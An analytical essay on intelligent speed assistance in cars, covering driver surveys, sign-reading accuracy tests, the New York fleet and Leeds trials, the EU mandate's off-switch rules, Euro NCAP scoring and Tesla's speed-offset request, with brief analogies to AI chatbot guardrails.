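Brake found that 67% of British drivers thought ISA should be compulsory in new cars. When the same drivers chose between two statements about safety features in general, 56% said drivers should be able to select which ones to use, and 44% preferred features with no off switch. So at least 23% wanted compulsory ISA but also wanted drivers to choose which safety features to use. They presumably understand a mandate as requiring carmakers to fit ISA while leaving drivers free to switch it off. People who work on the policy may see it similarly, since stakeholders interviewed for the University of Sheffield's *Promoting Intelligent Speed Assistance to Reduce UK Road Traffic Crashes* (2025) regarded an override as a condition for mandating ISA.

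The American answers overlap in the same way. Of the drivers who read about a limiter, 59% thought requiring it in all new cars was a good idea, but only 45% said they would keep it on. So at least 14% favoured requiring a system that they would not commit to using themselves. The gap was smaller for a warning system, with 66% in favour of requiring it and 61% saying they would keep it on.

One explanation is that drivers think ISA benefits other people more than themselves. On a scale from 1 to 5, the limiter group rated its benefit for young drivers and reckless drivers at 4.3, but its usefulness to themselves at 3.6. Bonnefon and colleagues found a stronger version of this attitude towards self-driving cars. Their participants approved of cars that would sacrifice passengers to save more people, but did not want to buy one. Similarly, 66% of Brake's respondents said they would pay more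 for features that protect people inside the car, compared with 51% for features that protect people outside it.

Drivers may also switch speed assistance off because keeping to the limit alone can hold up everyone behind them. A review that Reagan and Cicchino discuss found that drivers worried about becoming "rolling speed bumps" and about aggressive behaviour such as tailgating. A rule that slows everyone removes this worry, so a driver can sensibly support the rule and still switch the assistance off while the surrounding traffic speeds. Similarly, each of the two chatbot companies in the worked example wanted a common rule but loosened its product without one.

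Polls that find support for AI guardrails are likewise weak evidence that respondents will put up with refusals themselves, though they can show that respondents want companies to restrict what a chatbot does for others.

### Disliking the limit or disliking the errors

Drivers may turn ISA off because it correctly detects their speeding or because it makes mistakes, and surveys rarely separate these motives cleanly. In Brake's survey, 44% of those who had turned ISA off found it annoying and 31% did not think it would make them safer, but a beep can annoy drivers whether or not they are speeding. The German survey combined warnings, interventions and errors in a single complaint, which 53% of drivers shared.

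The clearest evidence that many drivers dislike the limit itself comes from the American survey, because the imaginary system made no mistakes. Reagan and Cicchino asked how acceptable it would be for the system to step in at different speeds:

| Speed above the limit | Warning acceptable | Pushing pedal acceptable | Limiter acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 mph | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| 5 mph | 52% | 39% | 34% |
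| 10 mph | 79% | 58% | 54% |

The rows differed only in how far the driver could speed before the system stepped in. At least 46% of the warning group would accept a warning at 10 mph over the limit but not at 1–2 mph over. These drivers accept warnings in general but object to one that enforces the actual limit, which is where the EU's version starts. Reagan and Cicchino expect that drivers in the United States would stop using ISA with the EU's narrow tolerances. A wider margin could lead more drivers to keep the system on, but it would let them speed by up to 10 mph before the system stepped in.

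After adjustment for other differences, frequent speeders were 21% less likely than rare speeders to find ISA acceptable, but they were just as likely to say they would leave it on.

Among 1,007 drivers in Italy who deactivated ISA and could choose several reasons, 44% wanted full control of the car, 19% said ISA spoiled the pleasure of driving, and only 5% said they did not trust the technology. Carboni and colleagues also report that drivers thought they could keep to the limit without help, and that a smaller share feared misread signs. "Didn't need it" was also the main reason Which? heard.

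Drivers might give that reason because they sometimes speed or because their system makes mistakes, and their answer doesn't show which. A driver who never speeds would seldom get a warning from an accurate system and so would have little cause to turn it off.

Drivers may be more likely to switch off assistance systems that work poorly, according to a survey that covered other systems but not ISA. The survey, commissioned by the federation of motoring clubs FIA, had 13,374 responses, more than four-fifths of them from Germany and Austria. MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) reports that 30.7% of drivers switched off lane keeping, which steers the car back into its lane, but only 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car in front. Drivers rated the cruise control as far more reliable.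 As reasons for turning lane keeping off, 54.4% of drivers named unpleasant interventions and 32.8% named a lack of reliability.

But the two systems differ in function as well as quality. Cruise control is a convenience, while lane keeping pulls at the wheel when the driver may have meant to cross the line. The survey also found no correlation between a car's age and its driver's satisfaction with either system. If technical faults were the only problem, owners of newer cars would presumably have been more satisfied, although MdynamiX suggests their expectations may have risen with the technology.

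### How one drive gives two accuracy scores

Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, thinks errors are a major reason why drivers turn ISA off. Its engineers spent more than three weeks driving three cars for a little over 4,500 miles on varied British roads. They scored the displayed speed limit in two ways. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results for each car:

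| Car | Correct share of the distance driven | Correct share of speed-limit changes |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

All three cars exceeded the 90% of distance that the EU requires for approval. But the MG displayed the wrong limit at about one in four speed limit changes, and even the BMW did so at one in ten.

A hypothetical drive shows how both scores can be true. Suppose a car travels 100 miles and passes 40 changes of speed limit. It misreads 10 of them, and each time it displays the wrong limit for 0.9 miles before another sign corrects it. The car has read 75% of the changes correctly, but it has displayed the right limit for 91 of the 100 miles, so it is 91% accurate by distance. The scores would be equal only if each error lasted 2.5 miles, the average distance between changes.

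The real figures give a rough estimate of how long the errors lasted. If every error began at a change of limit, the MG's typical error lasted about a third of the average stretch between changes, because 8.7% is about a third of 25.7%. The BMW's lasted about a sixth, and the Tesla's about an eighth. Long motorway stretches help the distance score in particular, because reading one sign correctly can add many correct miles. Reading several signs correctly in a town, where limits change often and pedestrians are about, adds little to the score.

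Drivers notice errors mostly when the displayed limit is too low. If the car displays 30 mph on a 40 mph road, a driver doing 40 is a third over the displayed limit, and under the EU's timings the car can sound a warning within seconds. If the displayed limit is too high, the driver hears nothing and loses the protection. The size of the error also matters. The Tesla was usually 10 mph out, while the BMW was wrong less often but by much more.

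Some of the mistakes were ones no human driver would make. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports that all three cars displayed limits that do not legally exist in the UK (5, 10, 15 and 100 mph). Passingham explains in *Is technology ruining new cars?* that a camera can misread an unofficial 5 mph sign as 50, or a "3 t" weight limit as 30. One brand that was new to Britain had not programmed its cars to recognise the national speed limit sign. Thatcham's engineers want carmakers to filter out impossible readings, which can also make a car brake or accelerate suddenly if ISA is linked to its cruise control.

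Thatcham's chief engineer for these systems, Yousif Al-Ani, told Auto Express that such errors are "exactly why people are turning the speed-limit assist off". But the tests covered only three cars and measured errors, not how drivers responded to them. None of the surveys compares switch-off rates between cars with accurate and inaccurate systems, which would be a good test of the claim. Errors on this scale could plausibly lead many people to switch the system off, but the Italian answers and the American preference for a 10 mph margin suggest that some drivers would resist even a perfectly accurate one.

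Al-Ani proposes a minimum accuracy of 90%, measured by limit change, which only the BMW would have met. Euro NCAP, which awards European cars their safety stars, has already begun to check speed-limit displays on the road. Each car Euro NCAP tests will cover around 1,200 miles in at least three countries, according to Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests*.

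An AI guardrail's low average trigger rate can mislead in the same way as accuracy measured by distance, because most sessions never come near a restricted subject. A biology student would learn more from the share of harmless biology questions it blocks.

### Whether annoyed drivers buy a different car

There is little evidence that many annoyed drivers do more than switch the system off. Which? describes Eileen, a 75-year-old whose Hyundai reported an 80 mph limit in a 30 mph zone and tugged at the wheel as she passed parked cars. She had seriously considered getting an old car without the technology. That would mean moving to a less restricted product, but she is only one person, and the steering frightened her more than the speed warnings did.

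In the FIA survey, fewer than 40% of drivers said assistance systems were decisive in their choice of brand and vehicle. Drivers may also not learn how irritating a system is until after buying the car. Both points weaken the commercial pressure on carmakers to make ISA gentler or more accurate.

Some carmakers respond to what customers dislike. Dacia, Renault's budget brand, told Which? that it would not fit features its customers "don't want to use and/or pay for" just to earn Euro NCAP stars. Its cars have received one to three stars in recent years and still sell well. Other companies have fitted poor-quality systems. Euro NCAP's secretary general, Michiel van Ratingen, complained in 2023 that manufacturers had installed them "just to get the points". Passingham also reports a conflict between two sets of customers: insurers, who prefer cars that intervene early, and drivers, who find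 such cars more annoying.

### What drivers' own answers cannot show

None of these surveys measures how much driving people do with ISA off. It would be off for about 2% of all users' trips if each of the 46% in Which?'s survey turned it off on one trip in twenty, and for 46% if they did so on every trip. The effect on safety also depends on which trips these are, because turning ISA off on an empty motorway removes less protection for pedestrians than turning it off in a town.

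People also misremember or misunderstand their own cars. Almost a fifth of respondents to Brake's survey were unsure which safety features their car had. In the same survey, 8% of drivers said they had switched off the emergency stop signal, which flashes the brake lights when the car brakes hard, and 2% said they had switched off the event data recorder, but neither has an off switch. Since only about 10% reported switching off ISA, mistakes of this size could account for much of that figure. Brand names add to the confusion, because Mercedes calls its version of ISA Speed Limit Pilot and Volvo calls its own Automatic Speed Limiter.

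Software in cars can record when a driver turns ISA off, so these records could show how many drivers do this. EU rules require carmakers to report such data, but no logged switch-off rate for production cars appears to be public. Brake wants crash investigators to record whether a driver had deactivated safety features before any fatal or serious collision. For now, the best records of what drivers do with ISA come from trials in which researchers installed the system.

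## What happens when the system holds the car to the limit

In trials of limiting ISA, the cars record their speed and sometimes each override, so the results do not depend on drivers' memories. The trials show that the system greatly reduces the fastest driving, even when drivers can override it. The size of the reduction depends on how far over the limit a car must go before the system intervenes and on who decides whether the system stays on.

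### New York's city fleet

In the largest US trial, New York City began fitting limiting ISA to its own vehicles in 2022 and eventually equipped about 500, including sedans, pickups and school buses. The device stops a vehicle from accelerating past a set speed but does not brake, so the vehicle can still exceed that speed when coasting downhill. For most of the trial, the device took effect at 11 mph over the speed limit, a margin the city chose partly to help drivers get used to it. Drivers could press a button to override the device for 15 seconds but could not switch it off.

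In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) analysed 400 of these vehicles. They paired 270 of them with similar city vehicles or school buses that had no ISA, nearly always of the same make, model and year. They compared the 60 days before the device was activated with the 60 days after, using the same dates for both vehicles in a pair. Anything that affected the whole fleet, such as the season, should show up in both groups.

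Cars in New York are often stuck in traffic, where they stay under the limit with or without ISA. The researchers therefore counted only the time when a driver had an "opportunity to speed", meaning that the vehicle was going no slower than 5 mph below the limit (at least 20 mph on a 25 mph street). Only about 21% of recorded driving time met this condition and was within the city.

The ISA vehicles spent 3.17% of that time more than 11 mph over the limit before activation and 1.14% afterwards, a drop of about 64%. For the comparison vehicles, the share rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. The city did not assign the devices at random, but the two groups started out so alike that ISA is by far the most likely cause of the drop.

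The time ISA vehicles spent speeding by up to 11 mph did not change. The device reduced the fastest driving but did not make drivers more careful in general, and they could still do 36 mph on a 25 mph street. Severe speeding also fell least on slow streets. It halved on 25 mph roads, from 0.70% to 0.35% of the time, but fell by 82% on 50 mph roads.

A limiter with a narrower margin can reduce speeding more on slow streets. Yahoodik and colleagues cite results from London, where new buses must have limiting ISA. In 20 mph zones, the share of time buses spent over the limit fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another.

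The city's publicity made the New York results sound more impressive than they were. In January 2023, the NYC Mayor's Office reported in *Mayor Adams Announces Results of Successful Pilot Program to Reduce Speeding* that drivers of the first 50 vehicles had complied with speed limits 99% of the time and that hard braking had fallen by 36%. But Yahoodik and colleagues explain that the 99% refers to the speed the device enforced, not the posted limit. Their figures for the later group of 270 vehicles imply that these were already below the enforced speed for about 99.3% of their driving time in the city before activation, compared with 99.7% afterwards.

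Drivers of the first 50 vehicles used the override hundreds of times in four months, according to Streetsblog NYC's *City Workers Drove Slower in Speed Governor Pilot* (2023). That is fewer than five times per vehicle per month, for a few seconds each time. Drivers may have used some of these overrides to correct the device rather than to resist the limit, because it sometimes confused a fast road with a slower one beside or beneath it.

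### British drivers who could override

Between 2004 and 2006, the University of Leeds led a trial in which drivers could override the system much more freely. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) covers 79 people who each drove a Skoda fitted with ISA for six months. About half were private motorists who had answered newspaper advertisements, and the rest drove for work, mostly for local councils. ISA was off for the first month, on for the next four and off again for the last.

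According to *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008), the system ignored the accelerator when the driver tried to exceed the speed limit, and could brake gently on hills. To override it, the driver pressed a red button on the steering wheel or pushed the accelerator to the floor. The limiter came back on when the car slowed below the limit or entered a new speed zone. Drivers could therefore override it for a whole stretch of motorway with one press, whereas New York's drivers had to press again every 15 seconds.

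| Speed limit | Distance over the limit, before ISA | With ISA on | After ISA | Distance with ISA overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43% | 42% | 47% | 13% |
| 30 mph | 40% | 35% | 39% | 8% |
| 40 mph | 28% | 24% | 28% | 8% |
| 50 mph | 28% | 24% | 29% | 7% |
| 60 mph | 7% | 6% | 8% | 1% |
| 70 mph | 31% | 25% | 33% | 16% |

The reductions on 20 mph and 60 mph roads were not statistically significant. The drivers covered little distance on 20 mph roads and rarely exceeded the limit on 60 mph roads, which were mostly rural and winding.

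These reductions are smaller than New York's 64%, but Lai and colleagues counted any speed above the limit, while the New York figure covers only severe speeding. The British system reduced the fastest driving most. On 70 mph roads, the speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance fell from 78 mph to just under 74 mph, and on 30 mph roads it fell from about 35 mph to 32 mph. Lai and Carsten also report in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver* that speeds varied less.

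Overriding explains only part of the speeding that remained. The designers gave the limiter some slack so that cars could reach the limit uphill, which let them go slightly over it on the flat. On 30 mph roads, drivers were over the limit for 35% of the distance but had overridden ISA for only 8%, so at least about three-quarters of the speeding happened with the limiter engaged. On 70 mph roads, overriding could account for up to about two-thirds of the speeding.

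Speeding returned to about its old level once the researchers turned ISA off, so four months of restriction had not created a lasting habit. Drivers also overrode the system more often as they gained experience with it. Lai and colleagues could not identify a point at which this levelled off, so drivers might have overridden it even more in a longer trial.

### Whether the worst speeders override most

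An off switch could remove a larger share of the benefit than the share of drivers who use it. Suppose a fifth of drivers do 60% of the speeding, and ISA halves speeding for anyone who keeps it on. Speeding falls by 50% if everyone keeps it on, but by only 20% if that fifth switch it off.

Lai and colleagues concluded that those who need ISA most tend to use it least. Men overrode it more than women, and younger drivers more than older ones. But the evidence is weaker for people who had said before the trial that they intended to speed:

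| Drivers | Overridden on 30 mph roads | Overridden on 70 mph roads | Overridden on all roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to speed | 7.8% | 20.1% | About 10.5% |
| Did not intend to speed | 8.4% | 11.8% | About 8% |
| Private motorists | 10.6% | 13.8% | About 9% |
| Fleet drivers | 5.5% | 19.6% | About 9% |

The last column combines the published shares with the distance each group drove on each type of road. People who intended to speed overrode ISA much more on 70 mph roads but slightly less on 30 mph roads, where they were more likely to meet pedestrians. Lai and colleagues describe this as selective overriding rather than consistently aggressive driving. Many drivers also felt ISA made overtaking and keeping up with fast traffic riskier, which would give them a reason to override it on motorways.

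Intention to speed explained only 11% of the variation in how much these drivers sped, so the heaviest speeders might have overridden ISA more than these groups suggest. But ISA appeared to reduce speeding about equally for drivers who intended to speed and those who did not. It also seemed to slow men and younger drivers more than women and older drivers, even though men and younger drivers overrode it more.

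Overriding removed at most about a fifth of the system's benefit on 30 mph roads in towns and about half on 70 mph motorways. These rough upper bounds come from dividing the distance driven with the system overridden by the distance originally driven over the limit, and they assume drivers would have been speeding for every overridden mile.

This estimate leaves out people who would refuse the system altogether, because every participant had agreed to drive a car with ISA. *The potential for intelligent speed adaptation (ISA) to assist with road safety* (Tate, Frith and colleagues, 2024) reviewed later research and found that drivers prefer the less restrictive forms of ISA, although the more restrictive ones reduce speed more. It also found that the more a system intervenes, the more common it has to be in other cars before drivers are willing to install it. This fits the finding that some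 drivers support a rule for everyone but would not keep the system on themselves.

New York fitted limiting ISA to vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or frequent speeding alerts, and their drivers could not refuse it. Yahoodik and colleagues analysed 130 of these vehicles and found that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49% between the month before installation and the month after, though milder speeding rose slightly. These vehicles had no comparison group, and because the city picked them for their bad records, some drivers might have slowed down anyway.

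The same problem affects the researchers' finding that ISA helped the worst drivers most. In the main group, 109 of the 115 vehicles with the worst records improved, compared with 89 of the 116 with the best. A vehicle that had an unusually bad two months is likely to do better in the next two whether or not it has ISA. The evaluation does not compare the worst and best among the vehicles without ISA, which would have shown how much of the difference this explains.

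Who opts out may matter much more for some AI guardrails than for ISA. Many drivers speed, so ISA can prevent a good deal of harm even if the most determined speeders override it. But a guardrail against biological attacks loses nearly all its value if the few people who would attempt one move to another product, even if every other customer stays.

### When the employer chooses the restriction

A city worker in New York cannot remove the limiter or bring a different truck to work. The fleet's managers control the settings, and Yahoodik and colleagues note that managers can change them remotely if a driver misuses the override. Tate and colleagues conclude that ISA without an override can work in a job where the driver must use it.

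The British fleet drivers overrode ISA about half as often as private motorists on 30 mph roads but more often on 70 mph roads. The fleet drivers could override it freely, so the comparison reflects their attitudes and working habits more than an employer's power to impose a restriction. The private motorists drove cars that the researchers had lent them, so their behaviour doesn't show whether an irritated owner would buy a different car.

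Monitoring may add to the effect of the limiter. In interviews that Tate and colleagues conducted in New Zealand, fleet drivers were more careful when their cars sent data to their workplace. New York tracks its entire fleet, so tracking alone cannot explain the difference there between vehicles with and without ISA. But a private owner, with no tracking and no employer to act on it, might respond less to the same device.

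Employers also have commercial reasons to want the restriction. Fleet managers who had tried speed-limiting ISA reported fewer speeding violations and lower maintenance costs, and one estimated that preventable collisions had fallen by 30% (IIHS 2026, summarising *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, a study by the US transport department's Volpe Center). IIHS suggests that a company competing for contracts can use ISA to show its commitment to safety. Competition in this market could therefore help to spread a restriction that drivers might not choose themselves.

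The evidence behind this advice is thin. IIHS attributes the findings to conversations with eight fleet managers, whereas Global NCAP's *IIHS outlines best practices for active ISA in commercial fleets* mentions 13 fleet operators and six other stakeholders. Either way, the sample is small and consists of companies that had chosen to try ISA. The 30% figure is one company's own estimate, and other changes at the company could have contributed to it.

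Like a fleet manager, a business that buys an AI assistant for its staff chooses the product and may welcome guardrails that spare it a lawsuit, even if employees dislike them. But an employee can open another chatbot on a phone, so the fleet results apply best to workplaces that can block other AI products.

### Limiters for convicted speeders

Courts and legislators can impose ISA on the private drivers who are least likely to choose it. Yahoodik and colleagues describe a crash that killed nine people after a driver with a history of speeding ran a red light at 103 mph. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that ISA could prevent such crashes, and in January 2024 it recommended that all new vehicles have at least the warning type.

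The next month, the District of Columbia passed the first US law on ISA, which requires drivers convicted of speeding or reckless driving to have limiting ISA in their vehicles. By October 2024, legislators in New York State had proposed a similar requirement for anyone with six or more speeding tickets in a year, or 11 or more licence points in 18 months. Yahoodik and colleagues report no results from the District's law, but suggest that New York City's experience could guide it.

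Research on offenders offers some support for these laws. Tate and colleagues conclude that ISA improves repeat offenders' behaviour when it both controls their speed and comes with rewards. Rewards look less promising without that control, because in fleets with ISA that only advised drivers, incentives worked better for people who already followed the rules than for those who broke them. This is a reason to control serious offenders' speed directly rather than rely on rewards to slow them down.

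City vehicles are still an imperfect guide to how such laws will work. New York's managers control every vehicle a driver uses for work and can see when it is speeding. A convicted driver might borrow a car without a limiter, so a court would need a way to check which car the person was driving.

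## The EU rule that makes speed assistance compulsory but lets drivers switch it off

New York's fleet managers decide whether a city truck has a limiter, and the driver cannot switch it off. The EU requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) in every new car, van, bus and truck, but lets the driver switch it off. Carmakers can therefore no longer win customers by leaving ISA out, though they can still compete over how mild it is and how quickly a driver can silence it.

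### What carmakers have to fit, and since when

EU countries check most vehicles through type-approval, in which an authority approves a model once and the carmaker may then sell any number of identical vehicles. The EU's 2019 law phased in intelligent speed assistance (ISA) over two years. From 6 July 2022, authorities had to refuse approval to any new model without it. From 7 July 2024, they also had to refuse to register new vehicles without it, including those of older models. Between those dates, a buyer could avoid ISA by choosing a new car whose model was approved before July 2022.

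The law required the Commission to publish the technical rules at least 15 months before the speed assistance requirement first applied. The Commission published them in November 2021, giving carmakers less than eight months' notice.

The law requires ISA to have an off switch and to leave drivers able to exceed the limit, so New York's device would not comply. The European Commission explains this caution in its technical rules by noting that signs may be missing, vandalised or wrongly placed. The driver therefore stays responsible for the car's speed, and ISA provides only best-effort assistance.

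Carmakers also choose how the car responds to speeding. The Commission reasoned that some methods do not suit some vehicles, so it specified several that it considered comparably safe and effective:

| Type of feedback | When it starts after the car passes the limit | Longest it may last |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing light, then a sound | Sound after 3 to 6 seconds | Sound stops after 5 seconds |
| Flashing light, then a pedal that vibrates or pushes back | Pedal after 3 to 6 seconds | Pedal stops after 12 seconds |
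| Pedal that pushes back, with no light | Within 1.5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Limiter | Within 1.5 seconds | No maximum |

These options differ a lot in how much they restrict the driver. A limiter keeps working until the driver overrides it or switches it off. Once a warning sound stops, it normally returns only after the car has dropped below the limit and exceeded it again, or when a lower limit begins. Someone who drives on a motorway for half an hour at a steady 10 km/h over the limit may hear only one warning, but could hear many in a town, where speeds and limits keep changing. The warning is therefore most likely to annoy drivers in towns, where pedestrians most need it left on.

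The Commission chose these options before it could know how they compared, and acknowledged in the rules that nobody could assess their effectiveness in real driving until many cars had them. Drivers tend to prefer the less restrictive options, so a carmaker that wants to please customers has a reason to choose the warning sound.

### Four ways to quieten the system

The Commission's rules require carmakers to offer two ways of switching ISA off. A full switch-off removes both the warning and the requirement to display the limit, while a partial one removes the warning or limiter but keeps the display. Carmakers may also let drivers keep the flashing light without the sound or pedal feedback, and may add a mute button that ends one warning but leaves the system on, so some cars offer more ways to silence ISA than others.

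The rules attach three conditions to switching off:

- ISA must come back on at each start, though the carmaker may make this depend on the driver's door having been opened.
- After a full switch-off, a light must stay on to remind the driver. After a partial one, the reminder need last only 10 seconds, and the driver can cancel it sooner.
- Switching ISA back on must not take more actions than switching it off did.

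The last condition protects drivers who switch the system off and then change their minds. It does not make switching off any harder, since a carmaker can meet it with one button that turns the system off and on.

Parliament and the Council set stricter rules for automatic emergency braking and emergency lane keeping, which drivers can switch off only one at a time and only by "a sequence of actions". The same law has no such requirement for ISA, so it lets drivers switch ISA off with a single press.

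### One driver's week

Suppose Marta buys a new car with the sound warning. She drives to work and back from Monday to Friday, visits two shops on Saturday and sees a friend on Sunday, so she starts the car 15 times.

Suppose a driver switches intelligent speed assistance (ISA) fully off before driving to work. A dashboard light stays on for the whole trip. When she starts the car to go home, ISA is on again, but she forgets about it and drives at 56 km/h on a 50 km/h road. The displayed speed limit starts flashing within 1.5 seconds, and a warning sound begins after five seconds. The sound stops within another five seconds, although she is still driving at 56 km/h.

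On Tuesday she switches off only the warning, because she likes to see the limit. On Wednesday, with ISA off, she turns the car off at a level crossing and stays in her seat. ISA is still off when she restarts if the carmaker has used the exception for an unopened door. When her son borrows the car on Thursday evening, he gets the warnings even if she switched them off that morning. On Friday she switches ISA off for the motorway and back on when she reaches a town with speed cameras. Switching it on takes no more presses than switching it off.

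At the weekend she doesn't bother to press the button for such short trips. By Sunday night she has switched ISA off after nine of the 15 starts and left it on after the other six. If the car had remembered her choice, one press on Monday would have removed the warning from every journey, including her son's.

The default protects people mostly when drivers forget to switch the system off, don't care enough to do so, or share a car. It does little about a driver determined to speed who switches it off every time. That may be a serious weakness, since a few such drivers can account for much of the worst speeding. But drivers also have less reason to dislike the mandate than they might if they could not switch the system off.

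### What the default leaves to competition

The default works by making drivers switch ISA off again on each journey, and the carmaker decides how much work that takes. If Marta always wanted it off, she would have to switch it off 780 times a year, which would take 780 presses with a single button or 3,120 taps with a four-tap menu. A carmaker that replaces the menu with a button saves her 2,340 taps a year and breaks no law. In terms of the worked example with two chatbot companies, the legal part of *L*, the expected cost of loosening, is zero.

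Carmakers can also make the warning milder. The sound has to be noticeable, but the rules set no volume. The warning may also begin slightly late, because the rules allow a 3% tolerance and treat a speed within 1 km/h of the limit as equal to it. On a 50 km/h road, this gives the driver at most 2 or 3 km/h of leeway. That is much less than the 10 mph margin many American drivers wanted, so carmakers can do little to satisfy such drivers without an off switch.

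Few buyers may notice such details before they choose a car, so a quick off button could bring only a small commercial gain. But adding one may also cost very little, and a small gain is enough if manufacturers have no reason to leave it out.

### How Euro NCAP rewards more than the law requires

Euro NCAP's star ratings give carmakers some reason to resist this pressure. Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026) defines a default-on function as one that is active at the start of every journey and that a driver cannot switch off with "a single momentary push of a button". To earn points for showing speed limits, a car must have a display and a flashing visual warning that are both default-on, so Marta would need a second press, or perhaps one long one, to switch either off.

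Euro NCAP's condition applies only to the display and the visual warning. The EU rules let carmakers offer a setting that turns off the sound, which is probably what most drivers want to silence, but keeps the flashing light. A carmaker could apparently let drivers turn off the sound with one press and still meet the condition.

Speed assistance accounts for 20 of the 40 points in this part of the assessment. Displaying limits accurately, warning of hazards ahead and keeping the speed data up to date can earn 12. The other 8 are for controlling speed. A limiter that adopts the detected limit earns 5 of them, and cruise control that does the same earns all 8. EU law lets a carmaker choose warnings alone, so the points for controlling speed are given for equipment that the law does not require.

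But the speed controls don't have to be on by default, and drivers must be able to turn them on and off with "a simple operation". Drivers may also set them as much as 10 km/h above the limit. The points therefore encourage carmakers to offer a limiter to people who want one, but give no extra reward for a limiter that is already on when the journey starts, which would also affect people who don't want one.

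Euro NCAP has also begun to score how often a car reads a change of limit correctly, as well as how far it drives while displaying the correct limit. Each measure is worth 2 points. If false warnings are a major reason drivers switch ISA off, rewarding accuracy may do more to keep it on than requiring an extra button press to turn it off.

The scheme is voluntary, so it has little influence on a brand like Dacia, which sells well with few stars. Other brands may accept irritating some drivers if a high rating helps them sell to families and company fleets.

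### The switch-off data nobody outside has seen

The Commission planned to find out what drivers do with ISA. Its rules require carmakers to report three measures to the authorities that approve their cars:

- how much driving time or distance passes with ISA on and how much with it off
- how much passes with drivers keeping to the detected limit and how much with them overriding it
- how long, on average, drivers leave ISA on before switching it off.

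The authorities combine these figures and send them to the Commission. The first set was due on 7 July 2024, and more were due at least every six months for two years. So the Commission should have received at least five sets by the summer of 2026, when the duty ended.

Carmakers must report the on and off shares separately for sounds, vibrating pedals, pedals that push back and limiters. These figures could show whether drivers leave a pedal that pushes back on for longer than a sound. The comparison would be rough, because the brands that choose each type may attract different drivers. It would still be better than the surveys, which mix all the types and rely on memory.

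The collection method is also loosely specified. Carmakers may take the data from their own test fleets or from customers who agree to share it, and neither group may drive like the average owner. The result can also depend on whether ISA use is measured by time or by distance. If a driver spends half an hour in town at 30 km/h with ISA on, then half an hour on a motorway at 120 km/h with it off, ISA is off for 50% of the time but 80% of the distance. Averages that mix the two measures would be hard to interpret.

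In the preamble to the same rules, the Commission called it essential to assess by 31 December 2025 how the feedback types perform. Neither that assessment nor the carmakers' figures appear to be public. The Commission may hold both, but without them nobody else can check its judgment that a five-second sound and a limiter are comparably effective, or distinguish a carmaker whose customers like the system from one whose customers all switch it off.

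The rules protect drivers' privacy but make enforcement somewhat harder. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is not allowed to record individual speeding incidents beyond what it needs to work or what other vehicle rules require. There is therefore little record of a driver switching it off or ignoring it, except perhaps in the event data recorder after a crash.

### Cars the mandate does not reach

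Owners of older cars do not have to add ISA, so the simplest way to avoid it is to keep an old car or buy a used one. This gap will close slowly, because in a country that replaces a fifteenth of its cars each year, only about a sixth would be new since July 2024. Some older cars also have ISA, because models approved after July 2022 needed it. Drivers will still have plenty of cars without ISA to choose from for years, but the supply will shrink as those cars wear out, whereas downloaded AI models do not wear out.

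A buyer can also look for a vehicle that never went through ordinary type-approval. National authorities can approve vehicles one at a time and waive some EU requirements if the vehicle meets alternative ones. Importers use this route for large American pickups, so those trucks may arrive without ISA. Few people would import a truck just to avoid ISA's warning sound, so this route probably matters more for other safety rules.

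Some neighbouring countries have not adopted the mandate, including Switzerland, where ASTRA, the federal roads office, lists ISA as optional. Swiss buyers may get it anyway, since a carmaker may not find it worthwhile to make a separate version for a small market. The gap in coverage is therefore more legal than practical, as long as the large market has the stricter rule.

An owner might also try to disable ISA permanently. The Commission requires carmakers either to protect the system against simple tampering or to provide a second way of checking that it works. Inspectors must be able to verify its condition during regular roadworthiness tests. The rules thus treat permanent removal as a defect, even though drivers have the right to switch the system off on every journey.

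### Tesla's request to drive faster than the limit

In 2026 Tesla asked European regulators to approve Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that could itself drive above the speed limit. It steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road, ready to take over. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved it after testing it for more than a year and a half. RDW concluded that the system improves road safety if drivers use it correctly, and stressed that the driver remains responsible.

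The dispute concerns two functions. The first let a driver set a "speed offset" of up to 50% above the limit the car detected, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). The car would not always go that fast, because it also adapted to the situation, and it could not exceed 120 km/h on Finnish motorways. The second let the car follow the speed of other traffic when it could not reliably detect the limit.

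Traficom points out that a driver can already set ordinary cruise control above the limit, but a percentage applies to each new limit automatically. A driver who had chosen 50% could let the car do up to 45 km/h in a 30 zone and 75 km/h in a 50 zone without changing the setting. A car has 2.25 times as much kinetic energy at 75 km/h as at 50.

#### The case for the offset

Tesla gave the Finnish regulator two reasons for the offset. The car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise go too slowly, and a car that keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Tesla also maintains that the human is ultimately in control and can take over at any time, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. Estonia accepted a similar argument. An Estonian official said that speeding was still a concern but that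 the country had approved the system because the driver keeps final responsibility, Claims Journal (2026) reported.

Misread limits do give some reason to allow a large offset. In the British tests, the Tesla's errors were usually 10 mph. If the car reads 20 mph on a 30 mph road, it needs a 50% offset to reach the real limit, and a 10% offset would take it only to 22 mph. But the offset also applies when the car reads the sign correctly, so the same 50% setting could take it to 45 mph on that road. Letting the driver correct a misread sign would solve the problem without that side effect.

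The point about traffic is harder to dismiss, because some drivers switch ISA off out of the same worry. But if many cars match the speed of the traffic instead of keeping to the limit, they help keep the traffic fast.

#### The case against it

Traficom warned that the function enables deliberate speeding. Speeding is very common in Finland, and the agency expected it might be equally common with this system. It also worried that software based on deep learning could perform poorly in situations missing from its training data, such as a car going much faster than is normal for its surroundings.

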